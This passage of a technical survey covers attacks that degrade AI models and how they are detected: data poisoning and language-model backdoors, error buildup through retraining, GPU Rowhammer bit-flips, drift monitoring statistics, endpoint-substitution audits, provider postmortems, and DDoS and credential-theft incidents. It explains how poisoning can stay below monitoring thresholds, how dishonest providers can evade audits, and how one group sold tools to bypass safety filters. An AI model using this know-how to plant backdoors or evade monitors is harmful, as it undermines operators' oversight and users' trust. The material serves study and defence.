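| MNIST, convolutional network | Gradient cancelling | 99.13% | 89.58% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | Gradient cancelling | 66.65% | 53.43% |

A better search more than doubled the damage to ResNet-18 within a year, so the early failures do not show that deep networks are safe. Adding more poison did surprisingly little further damage. Gradient cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 13.7 percentage points with 3% poison and by 18.3 points when there were as many poisoned pictures as clean ones.

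These attackers had the training data and knew the victim's network and training procedure. Lu and colleagues also tested poison designed for a different model from the victim's. Poisoned digits made for logistic regression reduced that model's accuracy by 2.79 points but the convolutional network's by only 0.27. Poison made for the convolutional network transferred well to logistic regression, so a careful attacker would probably prepare the poison on a convolutional network.

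An attacker who controls the training process may not need to add any bad data. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that choosing which examples a digit classifier trained on first lowered its accuracy, although the classifier kept learning. In a separate attack with specially crafted examples, accuracy was still substantially lower after five passes through the data. Classifying digits is an easy task, and larger models train on far more examples.

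The amount of poisoned data needed to cause a general decline is also a practical obstacle with language models. Souly and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model a gibberish backdoor using 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens. Three percent of the same training set would be 7.8 billion tokens, over 18,000 times as many. The 3% figure comes from image classifiers and may be wrong for language models, but an attacker with limited access would probably find it easier to plant a backdoor than to make the whole model worse.

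### Errors that an average hides

Targeted errors can leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, whereas a general decline usually lowers it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on an acoustic classifier whose classes include trucks and cars. Changing 48 labels (0.5% of the training set) from "truck" to "car" made the classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

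Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples. If they were as rare in the test data, an attack that made the classifier get every truck wrong but harmed no other class would lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. *Poisoned Acoustics* claims that this limit holds for any attack method, but an attack that also caused errors on cars could exceed it.

The attack was surprisingly strong, since a 3% share implies about 290 trucks, so roughly five in six kept their correct labels. The experiment is worth repeating on other data before anyone relies on the figure of 48 mislabeled trucks. The general point is safer, and the problem is easy to remedy if the developer knows which classes matter. Measuring accuracy on trucks separately would have exposed it immediately.

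Language models have no such short list of classes. A medical model might answer well about most diseases but dangerously about a single drug, and a broad test might include only one question on that drug, or none. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that clinical researchers tend to share pre-trained models because training is expensive. A hidden error in one model could therefore spread to many systems built on it.

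### How retraining lets the harm accumulate

Many classifiers are repeatedly retrained on the inputs they receive. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an office retrains its spam filter every week or so, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that attackers can target any classifier retrained on data collected during use. The attacker doesn't need access to the original training set and can send a few poisoned inputs at a time.

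Suppose a filter starts with N clean messages and the office adds n new ones each week, of which the attacker writes a fraction p. After k weeks the poisoned share of the training data is

p · k · n / (N + k · n).

If the office starts with 10,000 clean messages and adds 1,000 a week, 5% of them from the attacker, the attacker's share of the total is 0.45% after one week, passes 1% in the third week and reaches 2.5% in the tenth. If the office compares each new filter only with the previous week's, each change may look too small to worry about. Comparing each version with the original as well would give the office a better chance of noticing the cumulative change.

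The office could train only on the last ten weeks of mail. The poisoned share would then reach 5% sooner, but the poisoned mail would leave the training set within ten weeks of the attack ending.

Errors can feed on themselves if the model helps to label its own training data. Say the filter wrongly marks an invoice as spam, nobody corrects it, and the next version learns from that label. Let b be the error that new poison adds in each round, in percentage points, and a the fraction of existing error that survives retraining. The extra error after k rounds is

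b · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹),

which approaches b/(1 − a) if a is below 1. With b at one point, the extra error levels off at two points if half of the old error survives and at ten if 90% does. If all of it survives, the error keeps growing by a point each round. Real systems won't follow such a tidy rule, and Nelson and colleagues tested a single round of contamination, so their results don't show how large a might be. It does seem clear that people should check at least some of the labels.

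A monitor can also stop training when accuracy drops. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) notes that this could halt a simple attack that feeds poisoned data to a continuously learning model as fast as possible, because the model's accuracy would decline gradually and visibly. The monitor needs test examples that the attacker can't influence, which rules out recent user data with unchecked labels.

### Filtering, provenance and robust training

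Nelson and colleagues proposed filtering training data by testing the effect of each new message. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared their mistakes on 50 other messages. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. The method failed against the targeted version of the attack, which was meant to block an expected bid, because the harm would appear only when that bid arrived.

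It also takes a lot of computing time for larger models. The researchers repeated the comparison five times per message, so checking 10,000 messages would take at least 50,000 rounds of training. That is feasible with a filter that learns from 20 messages at a time, but not with a neural network that takes hours to train.

Another of their defences adjusted the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages came from the attacker, so the office would have lost most of the benefit of having a filter.

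Methods that need less computation look for examples that seem out of place. Lu and colleagues tested three of these against their own attack on digit recognition, each time removing 3% of the training examples. They also tested a training method called MaxUp. The table shows how many percentage points the attack still lowered accuracy with each defense.

| Defence | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
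|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Remove examples with the highest loss | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Remove the most influential examples | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Remove examples with unusual gradients (Sever) | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Train on the worst of several random alterations (MaxUp) | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that Sever significantly weakens the attack, but this seems overstated, since about 76% to 88% of the damage remained. The poisoned digits were hard to filter out because they had correct labels and, for the two neural networks, looked much like ordinary ones. An attacker who knew about Sever might also be able to design examples to avoid it.

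Provenance records document where each training example came from. A developer can use them to exclude untrusted sources or limit how much any one source contributes, though they don't show whether an example is harmful. If an attack comes to light later, the developer can also find everything else from the same source. These records are less useful for a spam filter, which has to learn from strangers' mail, and an attacker with many accounts can stay below a per-account limit.

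In robust training, the developer changes the learning method so that a few bad examples have less effect. Vassilev and colleagues list several approaches, including voting among multiple models and a "trimmed" loss, which ignores the examples that fit worst. Trimming could also discard genuine examples of rare cases, such as an unusual disease. Voting takes a lot of computing power, as described earlier.

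### Repairing a poisoned model

After an attack, the quickest repair is usually to restore an earlier version of the model. This takes little computation, but the developer has to know when the poisoning began. In the weekly retraining example, an office that discovers the attack in the tenth week has to return to the original filter and loses ten weeks of learning about new kinds of spam. If it can identify the attacker's messages, it can recover most of that learning by retraining on the rest of the saved mail.

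*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that repair a model after training or detect inputs that trigger its bad behaviour. These methods require access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. Further training takes less computation than retraining from scratch but may leave some of the damage in place, as when the gibberish backdoor survived alignment training.

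Retraining from scratch on clean data is the most reliable repair, and its cost depends mainly on the size of the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, needed about 2 × 10²² operations. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that is about 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000. A model that needed a thousand times as much computation would cost $28 million. The developer of a large language model would therefore want strong evidence of poisoning before retraining, while a spam filter is cheap enough to retrain on suspicion.

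### Changing a model's parameters in memory

An attacker can also damage a model after training, while it is in a GPU's memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory cells store each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away and needs regular refreshing. A program that reads one row of cells quickly enough can make the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, so some bits flip before the next refresh.

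The researchers attacked an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud, and flipped eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested. A single flip could reduce the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The parameters were 16-bit numbers with five exponent bits. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, so a parameter of 0.0625 becomes 4,096 and can dominate its layer's output.

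The attack doesn't change the model file on disk, so its hash still matches, and reloading the file would restore the correct parameters until the next attack. The attacker has to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's data into a vulnerable part of the memory. Someone who can only send prompts to an endpoint can't do this directly.

In these experiments, the GPU's error-correcting memory was off. This feature stores extra bits that let the GPU correct any single flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two flipped bits. The extra bits take up 6.25% as much space as the data they protect. The feature can slow the GPU down and is optional on some cloud services. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer.

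Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that this defence is no longer enough. They read the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection, and produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With so many flips, two sometimes landed in the same block. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it.

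Error correction therefore mostly turned a loss of integrity into a denial of service. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker who could resume immediately might keep the GPU out of use a quarter of the time. The GPU also permanently retires each damaged row of memory, and after 512 such errors it can be returned as defective.

Some errors still got through without warning, because three flips in one block can cause the GPU to "correct" the data to a wrong value. Triple flips were rare. With error correction off, the researchers found two across four GPUs, compared with 387 double flips. They still managed to take control of the computer that housed the A6000 by using errors that occurred with error correction on. All four GPUs had GDDR6 memory, whereas data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100 use a different type, so the error rates may not apply to the chips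 that run the largest AI services.

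## How a fall in accuracy is measured in deployed models

Researchers who poison a model in an experiment know when the attack happened, so they can test the model before and after it. The operator of a live service may not know whether accuracy has fallen, and most users' questions come without a correct answer to check against. Operators therefore rely on several imperfect measures, each of which can stay steady while users get worse answers.

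### What each measure can miss

The standard measure is held-out accuracy. The operator sends a fixed set of questions with known answers to the live endpoint at regular intervals. The score covers only the kinds of question in the set, so it would probably miss a planted error about a single drug, the danger raised earlier for clinical models. The score can also be too high if the questions have leaked into the training data and the model has memorised the answers.

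The average can also hide a collapse in a small group, as it did with the trucks mistaken for cars, and it need not fall at all if other groups improve. Suppose 3% of the questions to a council's chatbot are in Welsh, and an update slightly improves its English but ruins its Welsh:

| | Share of questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Welsh | 3% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
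| All | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Measuring error by class or user group would reveal a fall in accuracy limited to some groups, but checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If an operator tests 40 groups at the 5% significance level, about two will appear to have changed even if none has.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its hit rate, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A common summary sorts the answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

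calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |hit rate in band b − average confidence in band b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Say a model answers 600 questions with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. If 570 of the confident answers and 280 of the others are right, its accuracy is 85% and its calibration error is zero. If an update changes those numbers to 530 and 320, accuracy is still 85%, but the calibration error is eight percentage points. An office that checks only the less confident answers would now let 70 mistakes through instead of 30.

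A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example by guessing at random on yes-or-no questions with 50% confidence each time. Outsiders may also lack the data to measure calibration. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven providers of language models, four of which did not return the probabilities of the tokens their models chose.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that have the intended effect. An operator can measure it by regularly attacking its own model, but only with attacks it knows about. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate of those attacks is probably below 1%, but the model could still have a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The rate can also fall because the model has become less capable and no longer understands disguised requests.

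Operators can measure how often a deployed model agrees with a reference model without knowing the correct answers. The operator sends the same questions to the live endpoint and to a trusted copy, and counts how often the final answers match. If they differ on 2% of questions, the live model's accuracy can be at most two percentage points lower than the copy's, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. A high rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because the live model may be less accurate, more accurate, or equally accurate but wrong on different questions.

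The human correction rate depends partly on how many errors people catch. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 12% during a busy month, while the share of errors that staff catch falls from 80% to 60%. They then correct 7.2% of outputs instead of 8%, so the model appears to have improved. User complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but users can't complain about a wrong answer they believe. News of a decline may also prompt complaints about faults that were always there.

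### How many test items it takes

Small declines are difficult to distinguish from chance. If an operator tests a different random sample of n items in each of two periods, and the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number needed per period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, in a two-sided test. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, known as the test's power. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700 items per period, while a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680. An operator who can check 500 answers a day would need about a month of data from before a one-point fall and another month from after it.

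Measuring accuracy for a small group takes an even larger random sample. If 3% of traffic is in Welsh, the sample has to include nearly 23,000 requests to contain 680 Welsh ones. Collecting Welsh questions on purpose takes much less work.

Using the same questions in both periods also helps, because most of them will be easy or hard for both versions of the model. Let δ be the fall in accuracy and d the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. The number of questions needed is then about

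n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ².

Detecting a one-point fall in accuracy takes about 2,400 questions if only the old version is right on 2% of them and only the new version is right on 1%. It takes about 9,400 if exactly one version is right on 12% of the questions. A fixed set of questions can go out of date, or the provider can learn to recognise it.

### Testing every day

An operator who tests for a change every day at the 5% level will get many false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one.

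The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests. With 30 tests, the level for each is about 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month to 5% or less, but doubles the number of items each test needs to detect a one-point fall, to about 29,800.

Treating each daily test separately also wastes information about slow declines. On most days, a model with 90% accuracy will score between about 87% and 93% on 500 items, so a one-point fall can't be detected from a single result. The operator could instead keep a running total, adding each day's error rate minus 10.5% and resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. If accuracy falls to 89% and stays there, the total grows by about half a point a day until it reaches the alarm threshold. An attacker who kept the extra error below half a point would probably go undetected.

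### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known study of decline in a live service is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the study's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute about it is still useful.

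All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves). They concluded that GPT-4's March version nearly always guessed "prime", that the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and that neither worked out the answer.

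A revised version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure was close to 50% because the model called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it got almost every composite right and almost every prime wrong. The revised test may overstate the March version's accuracy, because more than half of randomly chosen composites in that range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30.

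Much of the decline also depended on the wording of the prompt. The 84.0% score came from prompts with an instruction to think step by step, which the June version did not follow. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a fall of about nine points instead of 33.

In the programming test, Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March but only 10% in June. The June version had added formatting marks around the code that help a chat window display it but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this counted a change in behaviour as a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the judge accepted 52% of the March solutions and 70% of the June ones. These results give no sign that the June version was worse at programming, though 50 problems are too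 few to establish that it was better.

I think the critics were right about ability, but the distinction would have been little help to a company whose software ran the code automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the effect on users can be very similar. The share of solutions accepted with the extra text and the share accepted without it show different things, so both are worth measuring. In a talk later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed sensitivity to the prompt as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with leaked test questions and uncertainty about what a test measures.

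The study also compared the two versions' answers with each other. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So its answers went from right to wrong on between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions, and from wrong to right on up to 4%. Some changes are random. On a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%.

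### Checking which model an endpoint serves

OpenAI had announced separate March and June versions, but providers sometimes change a model without telling anyone. They may quantize it (store its parameters with fewer bits) to save memory, or use a cheaper model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, look for such changes by comparing an endpoint's replies with those of a trusted copy. They define the similarity of two replies as the number of positions at which the text matches, and use it to estimate

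D = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two endpoint replies) − 2 · (average similarity of a reference reply and an endpoint reply),

always comparing replies to the same prompt. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. An auditor can check whether the measured D is unusually large by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating it.

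In simulations, the method had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models when it used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's openly released Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. At the 1% error level they used, they would expect to flag fewer than one by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Azure's and Together's passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers is a co-founder of Together AI.

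A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily less accurate. On programming tasks, D explained only about 39% of the variation in how much two endpoints' accuracies differed. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference replies, which might result from a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. The test detects that something has changed, and a customer can repeat it over time with an endpoint's earlier replies as the reference.

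Cai and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could evade many audits by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model, or by replacing only some of the replies. When 20% of the replies in their experiment came from a quantized model, Model Equality Testing detected the change no more often than its false-alarm rate. In general, a test of averages needs about 1/ρ² times as many samples when a fraction ρ of replies comes from the substitute model as when all of them do. That is 25 times as many at 20% and 400 times as many at 5%.

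Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the loss caused by quantization. The largest Llama model that Cai and colleagues tested scored 78.17% on a general-knowledge exam at its original precision and 77.84% with 8-bit parameters. By the sample-size formula, confirming a difference that small would take about 247,000 items per version. Few customers would notice it, though the loss could be larger on harder tasks.

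Auditors have since tried to make their tests harder to evade. According to *DiFR* (2025), which compares several such methods, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes only one reply per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it among about 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely. Because the audit repeats no prompts, it should look more like normal traffic. The test needs the trusted copy, so it works only for models whose parameters are public.

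Auditors usually fix the number of queries without knowing whether it is enough. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) instead estimates the number needed from the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns against comparing an endpoint with a single reference copy, because an honest provider may run the right model with different settings or software. Cai and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked two models for their most likely reply to each of 100 prompts. The replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

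Shadow APIs are unofficial resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. A fingerprinting program compared each endpoint's replies with those of known models and picked the closest match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the match was not the advertised model. When the researchers tested the program on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model only 3% of the time, so errors by the program are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

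Cost-cutting doesn't explain all 11 cases. In four, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open model with 9 billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small should score far lower. The program can only choose from a fixed set of models, so the true source may have been a model outside that set.

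An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still score poorly. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through all three resellers, even though every fingerprint matched. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The same endpoints looked safer under an attack that disguises harmful requests by reversing text, with an average harmfulness score of about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the official service. This may be because the model was worse at decoding the requests.

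Because resellers may switch models at any time, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a short check daily or every few thousand requests. A provider could offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can certify which software and parameters are in use. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced throughput by less than 3%. Like a valid hash, the certificate would not rule out earlier poisoning.

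### Quality losses that providers caused themselves

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a provider can make its own models worse by accident. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
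- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
- A code change in late August exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The software that picks the next token sometimes discarded the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

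Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, added Claude Opus 3 as another affected model on 12 September. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had already reported separate faults that affected two other models for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not make the final answer wrong. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If 0.8% of requests are affected and every affected answer is wrong, accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.28%. Under the sample-size formula, detecting that drop would take about 28,000 test items per period, all sent through the same routing as users' requests.

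Some users were affected much more than the average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages tended to go there too. Others noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

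The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), describes three changes to the software around the model. In March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten delays, then restored it a month later after users complained. The next change introduced a bug. Software that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, kept clearing it at every turn, which made the model forgetful. The last change was an instruction to keep replies short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

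Anthropic's developer endpoint was unaffected, so none of the API audits described above would have found these problems. Unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the server could no longer reuse earlier computation. A customer might easily have mistaken this for cost harvesting.

In both accounts, Anthropic says it never deliberately reduces the quality of its models, including to cope with demand. The faults it describes fit that statement, but customers cannot check it. The reduction in default reasoning also suggests that what counts as a deliberate reduction in quality is not entirely clear, since Anthropic knew from its own tests that the new setting gave slightly worse results.

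### Finding the cause

A fall in accuracy looks much the same whether it comes from an attack, a change in users' questions, a software fault or a deliberate change to the model. The operator can narrow down the cause by running a fixed set of test questions through both the live endpoint and a saved copy of the current model on a separate, trusted machine.

| Cause | Live endpoint | Saved copy | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
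|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift (users' questions have changed) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Recent questions differ from older ones, and the model does worse on them |
| Adversarial inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged | The failures come from a few accounts or contain similar alterations |
| Software fault | Worse, perhaps on some servers only | Unchanged | Restoring the earlier software fixes it |
| Tampering with the live system | Worse | Unchanged | A hash no longer matches, or access logs contain an unauthorised change |
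| Deliberate model change | Worse | Worse | Release records match the date, and the previous version does better |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Worse | Worse | Retraining without the suspect data restores accuracy |

Drift produces the same test results as adversarial inputs, a software fault the same results as tampering, and a deliberate change the same results as poisoning. Distinguishing an attack from an innocent cause therefore requires evidence about the inputs, the software or the training data.

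The timing of a fall in accuracy is a useful clue to its cause but can mislead, especially when several changes overlap. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine. A better test is to send a random half of the traffic to the old version and half to the new one. Both versions receive the same mix of questions at the same time, so a difference between them can't be due to drift.

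A suspicious pattern may be weak evidence of an attack if attacks are rare. Suppose an operator investigates 50 declines in accuracy, one of which was caused by an attack. If a pattern such as failures concentrated in a few accounts appears in 80% of declines caused by attacks and 10% of other declines, a decline with that pattern has about a 14% chance of having been caused by an attack. The pattern is a good reason to look at those accounts, but the operator would need more specific evidence, such as planted documents or an altered file, to conclude that someone caused the decline on purpose.

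Customers can do much less than the provider. They can save replies and later repeat the test with the same prompts and settings, which may show that the service has changed. They normally can't inspect the provider's software, training data or access logs, so they depend on the provider to explain the change.

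## Incidents and vulnerability records

Outsiders usually learn of an attack on an AI service from the affected company, often through a few lines on a status page. These statements are the best evidence of real attacks, but they rarely include enough detail to rule out other causes.

### ChatGPT, November 2023

The best-documented disruption of a large provider began on 8 November 2023. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), starts at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI announced a fix at 12:41 p.m., but ChatGPT and the API were still failing at 5:23 p.m. At 7:49 p.m. the company reported "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" (distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target with traffic). It declared the incident over at 1:21 p.m. the next day, about 25 hours after the first entry. The outages were intermittent, and OpenAI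 did not publish the total downtime or the size of the flood.

OpenAI had already begun investigating a separate "major outage" at 5:54 that morning, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it lasted about 90 minutes, after intermittent outages over the previous two days. The summary also attributes the morning outage to the attack, but OpenAI mentioned abnormal traffic only in the log of the later incident.

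The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first attributed the instability to use of newly announced features, which had far exceeded the company's expectations, and that he expected more instability. Heavy use and an attack could both have contributed. If a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60, an attacker has to add more than 40 to overload it. If new features raise normal traffic to 95, the attacker has to add only slightly more than five.

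Heavy demand can also look like an attack. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI's engineers mistook the rush of users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack. By November 2023 they had another year's experience of normal traffic, so their later judgement deserves more weight. However, they published no data that outsiders could check.

It is less clear who carried out the attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, citing OpenAI's support for Israel. OpenAI named no attacker, and a group that wants publicity has a reason to claim outages it did not cause. The Stack called the group Russian, and *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* described the attack as apparently tied to the Kremlin. That link now looks doubtful, because in October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group.

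A conventional flood of traffic would explain the outages, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the attackers used prompts that required heavy computation. Such floods were a serious problem at the time. Less than a month earlier, attackers had used a flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol for transferring web pages, to send record amounts of traffic to AWS, Cloudflare and Google.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

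DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of openly released models, reported degraded performance on 27 January 2025, when its chatbot had suddenly become very popular. The company said it was limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks" (quoted in The Record, *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after 'large-scale malicious attacks'*). Existing users could still log in.

CyberScoop reported that DeepSeek soon changed the notice to say that new users could register but might have difficulty. Registration problems continued on Tuesday, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) reports that the attacks never took the service completely offline.

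Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* reports that DeepSeek temporarily accepted registrations only from people with Chinese mobile numbers. This defence also harmed legitimate users, because people without such a number could not have signed up, even if the servers had room for them.

DeepSeek didn't describe the attacks or say who was behind them. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, claimed that large DDoS attacks had been under way since 3 or 4 January and that some of the traffic came from American addresses. Even if this is true, the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible, because attackers commonly send traffic through hijacked machines in other countries.

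DeepSeek had other problems that month which it did not publicly blame on attackers. *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* (Pandagle, 2025) reports that its web service was unavailable on 14 January and that its developer endpoint had trouble on the 26th. The case for an attack is weaker than in the ChatGPT incident, since DeepSeek mentioned no traffic pattern and a surge of new users could have caused similar symptoms. Limiting registrations would help with either an attack or a surge.

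### Denial of service in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE illustrates its catalogue with case studies, some of real incidents and some of security researchers' exercises. In the July 2026 data, it files two of the first 61 case studies under Denial of AI Service, and neither covers the ChatGPT or DeepSeek disruption. MITRE labels the technique "Demonstrated", which implies that it does not count either of the two filed cases as a real attack.

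The first incident involved MathGPT, a website that used GPT-3 to write short programs for solving maths problems and then ran them. Someone prompted the model to write a program that never finished, and the website stopped responding until its server restarted. The program used up the processor time of an ordinary web server, while the model did very little computation. The website's developers could have prevented this with a time limit on each program.

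In the second, an attacker who already has access to a victim's computer steals the login token of a chatbot's desktop application. MITRE notes that the attacker could delete the victim's chats, or send so many messages that the provider bans the account. With a ban, the attacker would be using a rate limit intended to protect the service to cut off one customer's access.

### Stolen accounts and hijacked computers

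MITRE lists no case of cost harvesting among the same 61 cases, but it lists several in which criminals used AI services or hardware at someone else's expense. In one, attackers broke into companies' systems through an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found passwords for cloud accounts that could run language models. They used a tool to check which models each account could reach and whether it had a spending quota. They also checked whether the account recorded prompts, which would have made the attackers easier to detect. They then set up a relay that let them sell access to others.

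MITRE estimates that this could cost a victim thousands of dollars a day. At $20 per million output tokens, $5,000 would buy 250 million tokens, far more than one person could read in a day. Large bills are therefore more likely to come from resale or automated use than from a single thief using a chatbot privately.

Another group, Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources. It sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with tools to bypass the safety filters, and buyers used it to make abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. This harmed the people in the images as well as the account owners, who lost money.

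MITRE separates such hijacking from cost harvesting by the attackers' motive, which probably also affects how they behave. A thief wants the account to keep working and so has a reason to avoid an alarming bill, while a cost harvester tries to make the bill as large as possible. A spending limit helps against both. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief, but a cost harvester may not need a key if the victim offers a free chatbot.

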